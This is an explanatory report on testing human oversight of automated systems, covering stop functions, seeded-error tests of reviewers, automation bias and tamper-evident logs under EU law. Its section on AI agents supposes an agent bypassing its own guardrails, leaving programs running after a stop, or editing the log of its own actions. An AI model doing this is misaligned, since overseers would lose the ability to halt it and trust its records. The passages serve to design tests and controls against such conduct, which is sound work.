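The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may start immediately. The same clause sets no maximum wait.

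Drivers can also take over without being asked. They can override the system by steering hard enough for long enough, or by braking harder than the system does. The manufacturer chooses the steering threshold, which has to be "reasonable", and justifies it to the assessors. The introduction to the regulation says the driver can override the system at any time, but a later clause lets the car weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, an exception that does not apply to a factory's emergency stop.

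The regulation's most useful feature for testing is that its ordinary requirements serve as the pass and fail criteria. These requirements apply to any combination of conditions the system is designed for, and the approval authority chooses the speeds, curves and obstacles, so a manufacturer can't tune the car to a known test. The test on public roads must include overriding the system with the steering wheel, brake and accelerator.

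The authority also simulates faults, but only one at a time, because the regulation excludes checks of simultaneous failures. Knight's losses came from the combination of a missed server, a reused signal and a missing counter, and testing each alone might have revealed nothing alarming.

### The time budget

An override is useful only if it takes effect before the harm does. The time needed has five parts, and the condition is

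*detection + alert + human decision + execution + arrival at a safe state < time to harm*

Suppose a trading firm can bear a loss of $5 million and is losing money at Knight's average rate. It will reach that limit in about 29 seconds. If detection and alert take the five seconds that EU law allows, cancelling the orders takes one second, and confirming that the program has stopped sending orders takes three, a person has about 20 seconds to decide.

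Someone can press a button in 20 seconds but can't diagnose a software fault that quickly, and Knight's staff couldn't do it in 45 minutes. The firm therefore has to decide beforehand which signs justify a stop, so that staff can stop the program first and investigate later. If the stop is instead meant to prevent a breach of the $2 million position limit, nobody can press the button fast enough. Knight's unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have reached the limit in less than one second.

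At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres during the ten-second wait for the driver to respond and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². If the driver doesn't respond, the car therefore needs at least 19 seconds and 524 metres to stop. For events the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the regulation requires the request to come early enough for the car to stop before that point without the driver's help.

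If the car detects an obstacle only 200 metres ahead, there are five and a half seconds left before the car reaches it, which is too little time for the takeover procedure. The driver's ability to override therefore does not improve safety in that case. The car has to brake by itself, and at 5 m/s² it can stop in about 130 metres.

At the benefits agency, notification and payment take longer than the review. Suppose a wrongly suspended claimant has three days before the rent is due. The letter about the suspension takes two days to arrive and a corrected payment takes one more, which leaves no time for anyone to look at the file. A text message on the first day would help this claimant, but giving the reviewer 200 seconds instead of 100 would not.

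A tester should time the whole chain, from an artificial fault to the safe state, because separate tests of each part miss the delays between them. The trials also have to include slow cases. If the trading firm's staff decide in 15 seconds on average but need a minute in one case out of ten, the average is within the time limit, but the firm still loses far more than $5 million each time they need a minute. Testing how quickly supervisors notice a problem and respond requires separate experiments with people.

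### When stopping is dangerous

A stop function can pass every timing test and still leave the system in a dangerous state. Guidance hosted by the European Commission describes an emergency stop as halting hazardous functions as quickly as possible "without creating any further risks". Cutting the power to a crane, for example, could drop its load. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires that loads neither fall freely nor creep dangerously when the power fails or the operator stops work. It also requires that vehicles with powered steering can still be steered after a power failure for as long as they take to stop. ISO 13850 excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

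A car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard too. UN Regulation 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach the hard shoulder when conditions permit. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid points out that a vessel may have to keep operating for several days to reach a safe state in port, while a road vehicle may need only a few tens of seconds.

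Stopping Knight's program would have left the firm holding billions of dollars in shares whose prices were still moving. This is why the EU rules also require trading firms to have other ways to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. The agency has a simpler version of this problem. If its software stops halfway through the day, the people it has already flagged might remain unpaid indefinitely. The safe state for them is to receive their ordinary payment, so the stop function should lift every suspension that no reviewer has confirmed.

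### When no person is fast enough

McDermid argues that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill. Their knowledge should also come from outside the system, as a judge's knowledge of case law does when software recommends a sentence. Otherwise they may click "OK" on every proposal. Where these conditions are not met, he argues that people should exercise control earlier, when deciding whether to put the system into use, and he asks for stronger evidence that the system can stop itself or reach a state of minimum risk.

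The simplest substitute is a limit that people set in advance. Before using a new algorithm, an EU trading firm must set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. Other controls block orders outside a set price range or above a maximum size. A tester can easily check these controls by sending one order just inside the limit and one just outside it, and seeing whether only the first gets through.

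An automatic cut-out stops the system without waiting for a person. Stock markets suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a defined range. EU trading firms must have a "throttle" that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. A person still decides whether to restart the system, when there is time to think.

The firm chooses the number, and its choice can greatly affect its losses. Knight's program made about 19,000 trades for each customer order. If they were evenly spread, a throttle set at 1,000 trades per order would have tripped after nearly two and a half minutes and some $24 million in losses. One set at 100 would have tripped after about 14 seconds and $2.4 million. But a low setting also interrupts legitimate trading, and staff who deal with false alarms every day may start switching the system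 back on without checking. A good test therefore includes cases in which the cut-out should do nothing. The car regulation includes such a case, in which the vehicle must not brake hard for a manhole lid or a small branch.

Human approval can still work if the system needs it only for actions that nobody can undo. If the agency runs 50 AI agents and each asks for approval 20 times an hour, reviewing every request for 100 seconds would take 28 people working full time. If only one request in 50 concerns an irreversible step, one person can review all of the irreversible ones and spend three minutes on each. Deciding what counts as irreversible is difficult. The agency can repay a suspended benefit, for example, but it can't undo an eviction that the missing money caused.

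The last resort is to reverse an action after the system has taken it. EU trading venues must be able to cancel or revoke completed trades if their trading system or their mechanism for managing volatility malfunctions. Testers can check reversal much as they check a stop, by seeing whether the earlier state is restored and how long that takes. Reversal works better for money and records than for physical harm, and only if someone notices the mistake.

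### Stopping AI agents

AI agents are even harder to supervise live, because they take many small steps that may be harmful only in combination. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every reply, but if she reviewed only overall patterns, she might discover a breach of confidentiality too late.

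One proposal is for a human overseer to set a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda contains rules, constraints and values, and says when the agent must hand a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's stated reasons, and revises the agenda. The proposal supplements live intervention, since the hand-over conditions determine when she steps in.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) offers a more mechanical version, in which software outside the agent checks each action before it happens. A policy takes the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns a probability that the step would break a rule.

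The history matters because harmless steps can add up to a violation. An agent at the benefits agency might be allowed to read medical files and to email outside contractors, but not to send such an email after reading a file. Ordinary access permissions cannot express that rule because they don't depend on what the agent did before. Written instructions to the agent make a violation less likely but cannot rule it out.

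Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as one step that such a policy can require. They argue that approval alone doesn't scale to many agents, may come after a violation has happened, and can be manipulated through a series of innocent-looking actions.

The design is easier to test because its policies are deterministic. The same inputs always give the same result, so an inspector can replay a recorded sequence and check that the software blocks the forbidden email. However, the paper reports no experiments and does not specify how to calibrate the probabilities. Someone would still have to decide whether a 2 per cent chance of a violation is enough to block a step.

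The main objection to both proposals is that they move human judgment to the design stage. Whoever writes the rules must decide about cases they haven't seen, and may feel in control while the agent does something the rules don't cover. Kaptein and colleagues themselves argue that nobody can fully govern an agent at design time, because the same agent may take different steps each time it does the same task. Runtime checks only partly answer this objection, because the software checks what the agent is actually doing against a judgment that someone made earlier.

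Baum and colleagues rely on repeated revision, which helps with frequent, small mistakes but is a poor defence against rare, irreversible ones, where even one failure is too many. For those cases, the agent needs a hard limit or prior approval. Advance rules also do not remove the need for a stop function, which Article 14 requires for high-risk systems.

Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can write code could in principle bypass its own guardrails, so the stop function has to be tested while the agent is working. The tester could give an agent a long task in a realistic but closed environment, press stop at a random moment, and count every action that follows. The count has to include actions by any programs the agent has started and any other agents to which it has delegated work, because these are also within the span of control. The stop has failed if, for example, a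 program the agent left running sends an email a minute later.

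## Testing whether the supervisor notices and acts

In the override test for the benefits agency, reviewers were told which flags were wrong. In ordinary work nobody tells them, and an override button that works reliably doesn't help a claimant if the reviewer doesn't notice the mistake.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. At a minimum, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. More demanding oversight requires the person to detect bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding form is synergy, in which the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone so reliably that the person and system together do better than either could alone.

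### Hits, misses and false alarms

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to analyse error detection. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error in the software's output. Suppose the agency's reviewers catch 60 per cent of the 50 wrong flags each day and overturn 10 per cent of the 950 correct ones.

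| | Reviewer overturns the flag | Reviewer approves the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag (50) | 30 hits | 20 misses |
| Correct flag (950) | 95 false alarms | 855 correct approvals |

The reviewers intervene 125 times a day, and only 30 of those interventions are right. They raise the agency's daily mistakes from 50 to 115: 20 wrong suspensions and 95 payments to people who are no longer eligible.

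The reviewers may still be worth having, because a wrong suspension can make someone lose their home, while a mistaken payment costs the agency money that it may get back. Each day, the reviewers prevent 30 wrong suspensions but allow 95 mistaken payments. That is worthwhile if a wrong suspension is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a mistaken payment. Someone has to judge whether it is before anyone can call the oversight effective.

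The theory separates two things that a hit rate mixes together. Sensitivity is how well people can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily they report an error on a given amount of evidence. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone.) The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.25 for 60 per cent and 1.28 for 90 per cent, with a minus sign for the corresponding proportions below one half. The reviewers' *d′* is therefore 0.25 + 1.28, or 1.53. A reviewer who guessed would score zero.

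Suppose a manager tells the reviewers to be more suspicious but gives them no extra time or information. Their sensitivity stays at 1.53, but they could raise their hit rate to 90 per cent by letting their false-alarm rate rise to 40 per cent. They would then catch 45 wrong flags a day and overturn 380 correct ones. This would satisfy a duty to catch 90 per cent of errors, so the drafter also has to limit false alarms.

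### A test with seeded errors

Suppose the law requires each reviewer to catch at least 90 per cent of wrong flags. Checking this on real cases takes a lot of work, because only one flag in twenty is wrong and an inspector would have to re-examine about 1,220 files to find 61 errors. Seeding the files with errors avoids this search, because the inspector already knows which of the seeded flags are wrong.

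Each day, the inspectorate adds three fictitious claims with wrong flags to each reviewer's normal queue of 250 cases. It also adds three with correct flags to measure false alarms. A reviewer scores a hit only by overturning a wrong flag. Noting a concern in the file doesn't count, because it would not get a real claimant paid. After about a month, each reviewer has seen 61 wrongly flagged fictitious claims.

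A reviewer passes the short version of the test by catching all 29 seeded errors, and the long version by missing at most two of 61. In each version, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 90 per cent has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. The long version is fairer to good reviewers, since one who catches 98 per cent of errors has an 88 per cent chance of passing it, compared with 56 per cent for the short version. But a reviewer who catches 95 per cent, and therefore complies with the law, would still fail the long version more often than not.

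As with the override test, the inspectorate has to choose the version in advance. It also has to score the reviewers separately. If three of them each catch 98 per cent of errors and the fourth catches 70 per cent, the team average is 91 per cent, but a quarter of claimants depend on a reviewer who misses three errors in ten.

The same arithmetic works for false alarms. A reviewer who overturns at most two of 61 correct flags has shown a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent would still produce 95 mistaken payments a day, so the agency may want a stricter limit, which would require more seeds.

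### What can distort the result

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because an error planted in a live system could cause a real error. The deployer would use them before launch and in training. In AESIA's aid-granting example, the software proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot this, mark it as wrong and enter the correct range. But officials in a test environment know they are being tested and will probably read more carefully than usual, so their results may be much better than their everyday performance.

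Fictitious claims in the live queue, like those in the override test, avoid this problem and harm nobody. But they have to look real, because reviewers would soon learn to recognise claimants with no earlier correspondence. Reviewers can be told that some claims are fictitious, as long as they can't tell which ones. If knowing this keeps them alert, the agency has to keep planting fictitious claims after the test, or the result will no longer reflect actual conditions.

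Seeded errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 per cent of blatant mistakes, such as income that the software has counted twice, but only 40 per cent of subtle ones, such as a misread custody arrangement. If all the seeded errors are blatant, the reviewer will seem to catch 95 per cent of errors. If real errors are half blatant and half subtle, the reviewer actually catches 67.5 per cent. The inspectorate could make the seeded errors more realistic by copying them from errors found on appeal, but the errors that are hardest to spot may never reach an appeal.

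The number of seeded errors also matters, because reviewers will start to expect errors if half the files in a test contain them. Seeding three a day raises the share of wrong flags only from 5 to about 6 per cent.

Unfair outputs are harder to seed as test errors, because people disagree about what is unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of recruitment software whose provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is an error by the provider's standard. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

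### What experiments have found

To test for synergy, researchers have to compare people alone, software alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, dated 2020 to 2023, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

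Combinations of people and software did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the software, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the software was better, the combination did worse than the software alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the sample shows the pattern clearly because the researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the software's accuracy the same across tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the software alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When it was identifying birds, the software was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse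 than the software at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often buy software because it is more accurate than their staff. But these experiments mostly measured overall performance, which counts all mistakes equally. By that measure, the benefits agency would do better without its reviewers, even if everyone agreed that the 30 people they help each day matter more than the 95 mistaken payments.

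The losses are relative to the software alone, and people judging hotel reviews still did far better with the software than without it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong to infer from the same results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because it rests on only 171 results, from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

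The 2024 analysis found that explaining the software's output made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working without it. But people can make those gains just by accepting more of the software's good advice, so the 2026 result does not show that explanations help them catch its errors.

Evidence from real workplaces suggests that people err both by trusting software too much and by overriding it too often. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites research on police in London, who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk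 score. More encouragingly, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of their screening tool's errors.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI coding agent may ask the programmer for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve such requests with less and less checking as they pile up. The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of this tendency unless the tester knows how many requests deserved approval.

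Suppose an agent makes 140 requests a day and one in 200 would do damage. A programmer who catches every damaging request approves 99.5 per cent, and one who reads nothing approves 100 per cent. Over a five-day week, the first programmer rejects only three or four requests that the second approves.

A tester can separate them by inserting requests that look damaging but do nothing if approved, then comparing the share the programmer catches early and late in the day. Too many of these seeded requests would add to the fatigue. At one a day, a single programmer would take about three months to reach 61. A team of ten could get there in a little over a week, but pooling their results would hide differences between members.

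Response times are easier to collect. A supervisor who approves a long script in under a second hasn't read it, but a two-minute response is ambiguous because the supervisor may have been reading or away from the screen.

### Driver monitoring as a proxy

UN Regulation 171, on cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises, has the best-developed proxy measure for attention. It defines driver disengagement in mental terms, as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. The car checks for this using physical signs, and treats the driver as disengaged if their hands are off the wheel, or if their gaze or head points away from the areas that matter for driving. The manufacturer defines those areas, which may not include the dashboard.

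In the 2024 text, these are the latest permitted times for each warning above 10 km/h, counted from the moment the driver lets go or looks away:

| Time | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Visual request to hold the wheel | Visual request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration |
| 8 seconds | | Stronger warning, always with a sound or vibration |
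| 13 seconds | | Alert telling the driver to take over at once |
| 15 seconds | Stronger warning, with a sound or vibration | |
| 18 seconds | | Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop |
| 25 seconds | Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | |

If the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, it may delay the first request to put hands on the wheel by up to five seconds, which also delays the later stages. Manufacturers may also skip stages or start with a stronger one. A driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings until the car stops itself cannot use the system again until the next start.

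These rules meet the definition of a testable duty almost perfectly. A tester can look away from the road and time the warnings, and another tester would get the same result. But a driver who looks ahead while thinking about something else would pass every check, as UNECE acknowledges. The time limits are also fairly generous. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in the five seconds before the first warning is due, and 650 metres in 18 seconds. Looking back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 200 milliseconds, although the manufacturer must also address drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

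The benefits agency could copy the method by requiring reviewers to keep each file open for at least 60 seconds. That would catch a reviewer who approves ten files a minute, but not one who leaves a file open without reading it. Before relying on the rule, the agency should check whether reviewers who spend longer on files catch more seeded errors. Carmakers could test whether gaze is a good measure of attention in the same way, by staging hazards on a test track and checking whether drivers with their eyes on the road brake in time.

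### Why the AI Act's clause on automation bias is hard to enforce

The Act requires providers to enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names one. They expect some providers to read the clause as requiring only a warning in the manual. They think this isn't enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a provider who never finds out whether the warning worked hasn't shown that its oversight is effective.

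Proving a breach would still be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. Courts do establish states of mind, such as criminal intent, but one bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias. A reviewer may have approved a wrong flag through bias, tiredness or a misreading. Psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and recreating the reviewer's working conditions for an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

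The duty also falls mainly on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. The provider designs the agency's screen, but the agency decided that four people would review 1,000 flags. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's separate duty to use competent, trained and supported supervisors should also cover automation bias.

They also notice that, because the Act mentions only excessive trust, providers have a reason to design systems that encourage people to reject outputs. In signal detection terms, this changes supervisors' response bias without increasing their sensitivity, and the extra false alarms may harm the people they affect.

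An experiment could isolate reviewers' bias towards the software's recommendations before anything goes wrong. The tester gives each file to some reviewers with the recommendation and to others without it, so that nobody sees a file twice. If reviewers judge 85 per cent of the cases correctly on their own, but only 60 per cent when the software recommends the wrong answer, the recommendation explains the 25-point difference. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that such testing could be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system. They would accept harmonised standards that refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist verified by psychologists.

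For many purposes, the law does not need to know why a reviewer missed an error. A rule that limits missed errors, whatever their cause, would avoid most of the problems of proof and protect claimants from reviewers who are tired as well as those who trust the system too much.

### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green's main argument is about the decision to use the software in the first place. Of the 41 policy documents on government algorithms he reviewed, twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. They assume people will catch the software's mistakes, which Green thinks the evidence contradicts. A rule based on that assumption makes matters worse, because it reassures politicians and the public about software they might otherwise reject. It also moves responsibility from the agency's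 leaders to its front-line staff.

Green's example is a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use a score that may not change any. He argues that officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

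The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) takes a milder view. It thinks carefully structured human oversight can work, but warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability.

How far Green is right about a particular system depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. If the benefits agency would have used its software anyway, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors save 30 people a day from a wrong suspension. But if parliament approved the software only because ministers promised human review, the rule helped to cause the 20 wrong suspensions a day that the reviewers miss. A seeded-error test can't settle whether parliament would have approved the software without that promise, but it would have shown parliament what share of the errors reviewers were likely to catch.

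Green accepts that better task design is likely to make people somewhat better supervisors, for instance if they make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. Dividing the work may also help. At the agency, the software could compare income records while the reviewers decided only whether a separated couple still lived together, which the records may not show. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate tasks in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. Their 2026 analysis linked some division of labour to better results, though it cannot show that the division caused them.

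Other design changes could backfire. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may stop careless overrides, but it also makes accepting the software's output the easiest choice, so reviewers may let more errors through. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. A more basic difficulty, according to Green, is that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one, and the software usually predicts better than the person checking it.

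Institutions can add further checks. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight: people who correct individual outputs, developers who watch for problems across many cases, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report while someone else checks whether the software's accuracy is declining.

The benefits agency could add a second reviewer as a simple check. If each of two reviewers catches 60 per cent of errors independently, and either can overturn a flag, together they catch 84 per cent. They also overturn 19 per cent of correct flags, or about 180 a day. In practice, the second reviewer will probably catch fewer additional errors than this, because a confusing screen or a missing document can mislead both reviewers.

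The strongest reply is to require the agency to prove that its oversight works before the software suspends anyone's payment, by running the seeded-error test with its own reviewers at their real workload. This would answer much of Green's complaint, because nobody could use untested oversight to justify the software.

Reviewers who pass at launch may still fail later. UNECE warns that the better a driving system is, the more its drivers trust it and the less they supervise it over time. The agency's reviewers may be most careful in the first month, when the software is new and they have seen it make mistakes. The inspectorate should therefore keep planting errors for as long as the software runs, and halt the suspensions if the reviewers start to miss too many.

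## Keeping logs that can answer a legal question

Seeded errors show how well reviewers handle fictitious claims. When a real claimant disputes a suspension months later, the inspectorate has to rely on what the agency recorded at the time. A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of a system's events. EU law specifies who must keep one and for how long, but is much less specific about what people must be able to prove with it.

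### What the law requires

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to detecting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. It has no such list for benefits software, so it doesn't specifically require those logs to identify the reviewer.

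Providers must keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. If the agency's software runs on the provider's servers, the provider may control most of the logs, so the agency needs a contract that gives it access.

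The six-month minimum is short for a benefits dispute. Suppose the agency suspends a payment in January, deletes the log in July, and the claimant loses her home in August. The agency would have kept the log for the minimum period, so the inspectorate would have to argue that six months was not an "appropriate" period.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties but left all three articles unchanged. It gives public bodies extra time for older systems, so if the agency's software is in service before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the provider and the agency have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

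The EU's Machinery Regulation sets longer periods. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (Murphy, 2026). The text on EUR-Lex requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, which must be available for five years after each upload. Machines with some autonomy and self-evolving behaviour must also record data on how their safety software makes decisions and keep it for one year.

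"Intervention" here probably means a change to the machine's software or settings, as it does elsewhere in the regulation, so the log need not show when an operator pressed stop. Both records are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance to an authority that makes a reasoned request, and the clause gives an injured worker no right to see them. The 2026 amendments kept both periods, but the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules. These must reflect the AI Act's retention duty for providers and apply by 2 August 2028.

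### The recorder in an automated car

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a "data storage system for automated driving". This records when someone switches the automated system on or off, when the car requests a takeover, when the driver overrides the system or the car suppresses the driver's input, and when an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre begins. A separate event data recorder stores physical data, such as speed, around the time of a crash.

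Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second. At 130 km/h the car travels 36 metres in one second, so when two entries have the same time, the record must also show which came first. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. National law determines who may see the data.

This record is small, but its designers knew that the legal question was whether the driver or the system was driving. Regulators are still working out what it should cover. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects papers on vehicle regulation, lists a British paper from September 2026 about what a car should record after it stops itself or leaves the conditions it was designed for.

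### The draft logging standard

The European standard meant to detail the AI Act's logging duty, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft. DIN published the draft's English version in June 2026, and the final standard is due in May 2027, about six months before the first duties for high-risk systems apply.

The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Suppose a reviewer cancels a flag, and the payment system should confirm within a minute that the claimant will be paid. If the confirmation never arrives, a log that records only what happens would not show the failure. The draft's definition counts the missing confirmation as an event, but software can detect it only if someone has specified what to expect and by when.

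For the AI Act's logging duty, the draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An inspector can check the version fairly easily. But the definition covers only the system, not the people supervising it, so the agency's software could pass this check every day even if the four reviewers approved every flag. The only heading in the draft's table of contents that mentions people who review results is in the part on biometric identification.

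The provider must also choose a level of traceability by answering a table of questions about the hazardous situations it has identified. The first question is whether any of the associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This rule is far better than the six-month minimum for a claimant evicted seven months after a suspension, but it helps her only if the provider listed eviction as a possible harm. If the provider listed only late payments, which the agency can remedy, it might still choose six months.

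The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard describes how to log, while the European one connects it to the AI Act. The international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026.

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 provides for logging during normal operation, during automated monitoring, and when a user or operator intervenes. That could bring the logging of human overrides into the European standard by reference. The draft also lists useful details to record, such as failed operations, retries and, where privacy permits, user identities. But it doesn't set a fixed data format, so an inspector may have to learn a different kind of log at each agency.

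### Making a log trustworthy

Most disputes about a decision depend on the order of events, so the clocks have to be synchronised. Suppose a reviewer approves a suspension at 10:31 and the payment system records that it stopped the payment at 10:32. If the payment system's clock is two minutes fast, the payment actually stopped at 10:30, before anyone had approved it. A draft for network management software from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, requires synchronised clocks and bars the software from overwriting its own log output. Another revision of the draft has the software report any clock that drifts.

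The agency must also be unable to change entries without being noticed. The usual method is a chain of hashes, which are short numbers that a computer calculates from data. Each entry's hash depends on both the entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry also changes every hash after it.

A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the time of the new entry as a four-digit number, divides the sum by 97 and keeps the remainder. In this example, someone at the agency later changes the logged time when the reviewer opened the file from 10:30 to 10:15, to make a one-minute review look careful.

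| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30, reviewer opens the file | 1030 | 60 | 45 |
| 10:31, reviewer approves | 7 × 60 + 1031 = 1451 | 93 | 85 |
| 10:32, payment stops | 7 × 93 + 1032 = 1683 | 34 | 75 |

If the forger changes only the time, anyone who recalculates the first hash gets 45 instead of 60. But if the forger also recalculates all three hashes, the chain looks consistent, and only someone outside the agency who already has the original final hash, 34, can detect the change.

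The toy formula is easy to cheat. Changing 10:30 to 09:33 leaves every hash unchanged, because 1030 and 933 differ by exactly 97. Real systems hash the whole entry, not just its time, and use functions such as SHA-256. That function has 2^256 possible results, and nobody has published a practical way to find a substitute entry with the same hash.

The agency should therefore send its latest hash to the inspectorate regularly. It can still rewrite new entries until it sends the next hash, so sending one every minute leaves it far less time to cheat than sending one every evening. The inspectorate can detect a change this way but can't restore the original entry, so it also needs a copy of the log that the agency can't alter. ETSI has drafted a requirement for write-only storage outside the environment where the software runs. Such storage is especially important for AI agents, because an agent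 that can write code might otherwise be able to edit the record of its own actions.

A cryptographic commitment works on the same principle but lets the agency fix a document's contents in advance without revealing them. The agency combines the document with a long random number and gives the inspectorate only the hash of the two. Later it hands over the document and the number, and the inspectorate checks that they produce the same hash. Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues proposed using commitments for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). An agency could commit to its decision rules before using them, and an overseer could confirm afterwards that the agency had not rewritten them to justify a particular result.

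These methods prove that nobody has changed the record since the agency handed over the hash, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. A colleague might have clicked "approve" on the reviewer's unlocked computer, and the chain would preserve the wrong name. The software might also stop payments without writing an entry. To find missing entries, the inspectorate has to compare the log with a record that the agency doesn't control. If the bank shows 1,003 stopped payments and the log contains 1,000 approvals, the other three stopped payments need explaining.

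### Why an intact log may not settle the question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty and be protected against tampering, yet still not support a legal finding. Suppose the question is whether a reviewer could have prevented a suspension. On Monday she has permission to cancel flags, but by Tuesday the agency has withdrawn it by mistake. On both days the log records that she approved a case at 10:31. She could have prevented a suspension on Monday but not on Tuesday. The log can't show this, because the two entries differ only in their dates.

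In Janssen's notation, *D* is the fact in question and *E* is the record. The record answers the question if some procedure *f* gives

*f*(*E*) = *D*

in every case the question covers. If the same record is compatible with both yes and no, no such procedure exists.

Janssen concludes that a record needs both a label that connects an event to a legal category, such as "protected data" or "suspension of a public benefit", and the relation that the legal answer depends on, for example that the reviewer's permission was valid when she clicked.

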